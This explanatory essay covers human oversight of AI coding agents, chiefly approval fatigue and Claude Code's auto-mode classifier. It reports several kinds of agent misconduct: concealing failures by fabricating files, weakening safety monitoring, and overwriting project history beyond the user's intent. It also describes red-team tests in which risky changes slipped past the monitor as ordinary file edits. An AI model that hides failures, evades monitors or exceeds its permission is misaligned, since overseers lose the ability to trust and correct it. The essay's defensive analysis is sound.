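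The record of an agent's work soon becomes too long to read. It includes the agent's reasoning, plans, tool choices and exchanges with other agents. If one day's log runs to 120,000 words, someone reading 240 words a minute needs more than eight hours to read it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. A summary is quicker to read but may be wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

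Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. An agent might copy 200 applicants' records into a test file to track down a fault, then move the test files to a shared folder, and the next day give a contractor access to that folder because they need the test results. Someone who approves these steps one at a time might accept all three, and the contractor would then have the applicants' data.

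### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share of accepted requests at 97%.

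Like a low override rate, a high approval rate proves little by itself. The later post also reports better evidence, from an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, it replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that the check would have let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

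These testers had little at stake, and a developer protecting her own database may check requests more carefully. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic sells the product that did well, so it has an interest in the result. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session resembles the vigilance decrement.

People seem to engage more when they are asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This may just be because a plan contains more to disagree with, but a developer can at least compare a plan with what she wanted. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which removes the single requests altogether.

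### How automatic checks replace some approvals

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's engineering post, auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Tools that only read or search run freely. Changes to files inside the project do too, because developers can review and undo them. A language model acting as a classifier allows or blocks everything else, including operating system commands, web access and starting further agents.

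The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the case again and reasons it through before deciding.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. About nine got past both stages, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that somebody noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder to catch.

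Anthropic calls the 17% a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who approve every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The August post adds results from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm.

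Outside testers have tried to defeat the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it protects. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence that the check works, because only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check.

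Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios. The miss rate was 81%, and many risky changes bypassed the classifier as ordinary file edits. A single error rate for an automatic check therefore means little unless you know which cases the testers chose.

### AI monitors as a first filter

An AI monitor such as this classifier can check thousands of actions without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. If the two-stage version checked 2,000 actions a month, ten of them dangerous, and its error rates held, it would block about eight dangerous actions and eight harmless ones. A person could properly examine those 16 actions, but not all 2,000.

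About two dangerous actions a month still get through, so somebody should also read a random sample of the actions it allowed.

The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The agent has presumably interpreted the request as permission to do this, and the classifier then misinterprets it in the same way.

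A second monitor therefore helps less than it would if its errors were independent of the first one's. Over six months, one monitor would miss about ten of 60 dangerous actions. With independent errors, fewer than two would get past both monitors. If half of the misses came from a misunderstanding that both models shared, about six would. The models that Fang and colleagues ran on head scans shared errors in this way.

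Anthropic has dealt with part of the problem by giving the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. This leaves out the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to label a dangerous step as safe, and the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions. But the remaining information doesn't always show where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

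Withholding one model's explanations from another doesn't remove assumptions that both learned in training. A model from another developer might not share those assumptions. A fixed rule such as "never delete the live database" doesn't depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, so an organisation should keep its monitors and their settings outside the agent's permissions.

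Agents that delegate work to other agents need extra checks. An instruction from the first agent looks to the second like a request from the user, even if the user never wanted it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when an agent hands it over, and reviews the full record of the second agent's actions when it returns its results.

### How experienced users supervise agents

People change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they do so in more than 40%. They also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one continuous period of work by the agent.

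Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users interrupt to supply missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of cases, and because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Like override rates, these figures don't measure what share of harmful actions people catch.

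People are less involved in agents' work on complex tasks. They were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help, although they may come at the wrong moments.

The most useful figure for designing oversight may be that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If only those actions required a person's approval, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need approval for about four of them, few enough for a person to think about each one. The estimate is rough because Claude itself classified the actions, and it did so one at a time, though several reversible steps can add up to lasting harm.

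Anthropic concludes that lawmakers shouldn't require human approval of every action, and that people should be able to monitor the agent and intervene. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment with testers supports the conclusion. AESIA advises keeping a human in the loop even when there are many actions to validate, which would be hard to do with agents without causing approval fatigue.

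### The work of managing agents

Wilmers and colleagues report that agents at Anthropic now work six hours for every hour worked by the employees who start and steer them. Employees have responded with "meta-work", which includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools to see what agents are doing.

Meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of agent sessions in six months, according to the same Anthropic study that Neely (2026) reports in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. This doesn't mean that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents, because a session can run for hours while its user does something else. Meta-work is also broader than oversight, since it includes writing standing instructions.

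*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their duration idle, waiting for a person to answer. Neely cautions that this figure counts an employee who goes home for the night as a bottleneck, and that one company's data are a weak basis for a general rule. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) adds that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An office that treats every idle agent as a problem will push its overseers to approve faster.

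Fortin also relays one engineer's comparison of overseeing agents to looking after small children, who sound equally alarmed whether they want a drink opened or have cut a finger. Agents' requests can also look alike, and then a person running four agents has to open each request to find out whether it is urgent.

### Why overseeing agents may wear people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the task and an accurate picture of what the agent is doing. They argue that long use of automated systems weakens all of these. Their argument applies Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents.

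AI agents may also create a feedback loop, because developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate models. A tired user may approve any summary that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can lead the agent to write more summaries of that kind, which makes later reviews harder. An agent might also learn which failures users tend to miss.

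Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's claim that current designs tire people out is well supported, but the claim of long-term decline among people who oversee agents still needs a direct test. Anthropic's testers became much worse at catching dangerous commands within a session, which shows fatigue rather than lasting damage. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest a loss of skill over months, but they come from another profession and don't prove that AI caused the loss. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also rely on people's own reports and on early research about essay writing. They present the feedback loop as a risk and don't measure it.

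### Proposed measures and the evidence for them

The paper groups its remedies into six kinds. The examples in the table apply them to a coding agent.

| Kind of measure | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The developer records her own view before she reads the agent's recommendation | Some experiments with AI advice, and users may dislike it |
| Decision design | Automatic checks handle routine actions, and people review related changes together | Anthropic's experiment supports automatic checks, but there is little direct evidence on reviewing in groups |
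| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants errors and watches for falling review times | Airports have tested planted errors, but review times can mislead |
| Training and exercises | Developers regularly write code without the agent | Mixed results for training in general |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Research on fatigue in other monitoring work |
| Role design | The person who approves a change doesn't profit from it | Mostly reasoning and cases such as Robodebt |

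Two of the monitoring measures are new proposals. One would track whether a reviewer asks for more information when more is at stake. This seems promising because programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment needed well-chosen checks to expose hidden defects. The other would track whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi do not test either proposal, or the six kinds of measure together.

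The advice to combine several measures is still sensible. Breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors keep working when an overseer is too tired to notice a problem, because they don't depend on her judgement at that moment. But when a company tracks its reviewers, they may start trying to score well on whatever it tracks. For example, a developer who knows that her manager checks for suspiciously short reviews can leave the review window open while she does something else.

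### Three objections

Critics might say that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. In Anthropic's data, users do adapt, by approving less and interrupting more. It is unknown whether they catch more errors that way, so the objection may be partly right.

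Other critics expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem. The paper partly accepts this but argues that people need attention to use an explanation, and that no screen makes up for an overly long shift. The experiments by Jacobs, Cecil and their colleagues also point this way, since explanations didn't stop people from following wrong advice. Relieving the user of routine decisions looks more promising than giving her more to read.

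The most far-reaching objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that current laws require oversight. They add that developers can't make AI this reliable just by training it on users' ratings, because users prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less careful. This is a good answer for today's agents. If agents become far more reliable, a person who checks every action will find even fewer errors, which is another reason to reserve her attention for the most important decisions.

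### A design for a coding agent

Suppose the city uses a coding agent to maintain its emergency aid website, and the agent takes 500 actions a day. The city could grade its permissions like this:

| Permission | Actions | Number a day |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed freely | Read and search project files, edit code in a separate copy, run tests there | 396 |
| Checked automatically | Run other commands, install software, open web pages, start another agent | 100 |
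| Needs a person | Publish to the live site, delete stored data, change a payment rule | 4 |
| Never allowed | Change its own permissions, switch off logs, send applicants' data outside the city | 0 |

The last row follows Anthropic's "hard denies", which include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier is designed never to approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

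The approval screen should state the effect of the agent's action in plain language, such as "This deletes 1,200 applications, and the last backup is from Monday". Approval should cover that one action and then expire. Otherwise the agent or the monitor may treat Monday's permission to delete a test file as permission to delete a live one on Thursday. Four approvals a day take 20 minutes at five minutes each.

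The developer reviews the other work in batches. Each time the agent finishes a logical unit, such as a new form, she reviews all the changes together before anything goes live. She also checks which data the agent copied and who can now open it, so she could discover the applicants' records in the contractor's folder. If the agent exposes the records before the batch is complete, she will find out too late, so the automatic check should treat any change to folder access as a risky action. Six batches at ten minutes each take an hour. The city can measure what share of errors she catches by planting some in a practice copy.

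The stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. It should withdraw the agent's passwords and access keys, stop any agents it has started and leave the last working version of the website online. Claude Code's trigger is a reasonable starting point. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to a person, or ends the session if no person is available. The city should practise stopping the agent in the middle of a database change, because a half-finished change can do more damage than either the old version or the new one.

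Each alert needs one owner, a deadline and a rule for the time until that person answers:

| Alert | Owner | Deadline | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocked actions in a row | The developer who started the task | One hour | The agent stays stopped |
| An attempt to change permissions or logs | The security officer | 15 minutes | The agent has no access to anything |
| Access to more than 100 applicants' records | The data protection officer | Same day | The agent works only with invented records |
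| The monitor stops responding | The technician who runs it | One hour | The agent may read files but not change them |

Each owner also needs a deputy. Because the agent stays restricted until somebody responds, a slow answer delays the city's work but doesn't increase the risk.

Spending ten minutes on each of the 16 actions the monitor blocks in a month adds about eight minutes to the developer's working day. In all, overseeing one agent takes her nearly an hour and a half a day, about half the time it would take to click through 500 requests. With four agents she would need almost six hours and would probably begin to skim. The city should therefore limit how many agents each developer may run, perhaps to two, even if the other agents have to wait for her.
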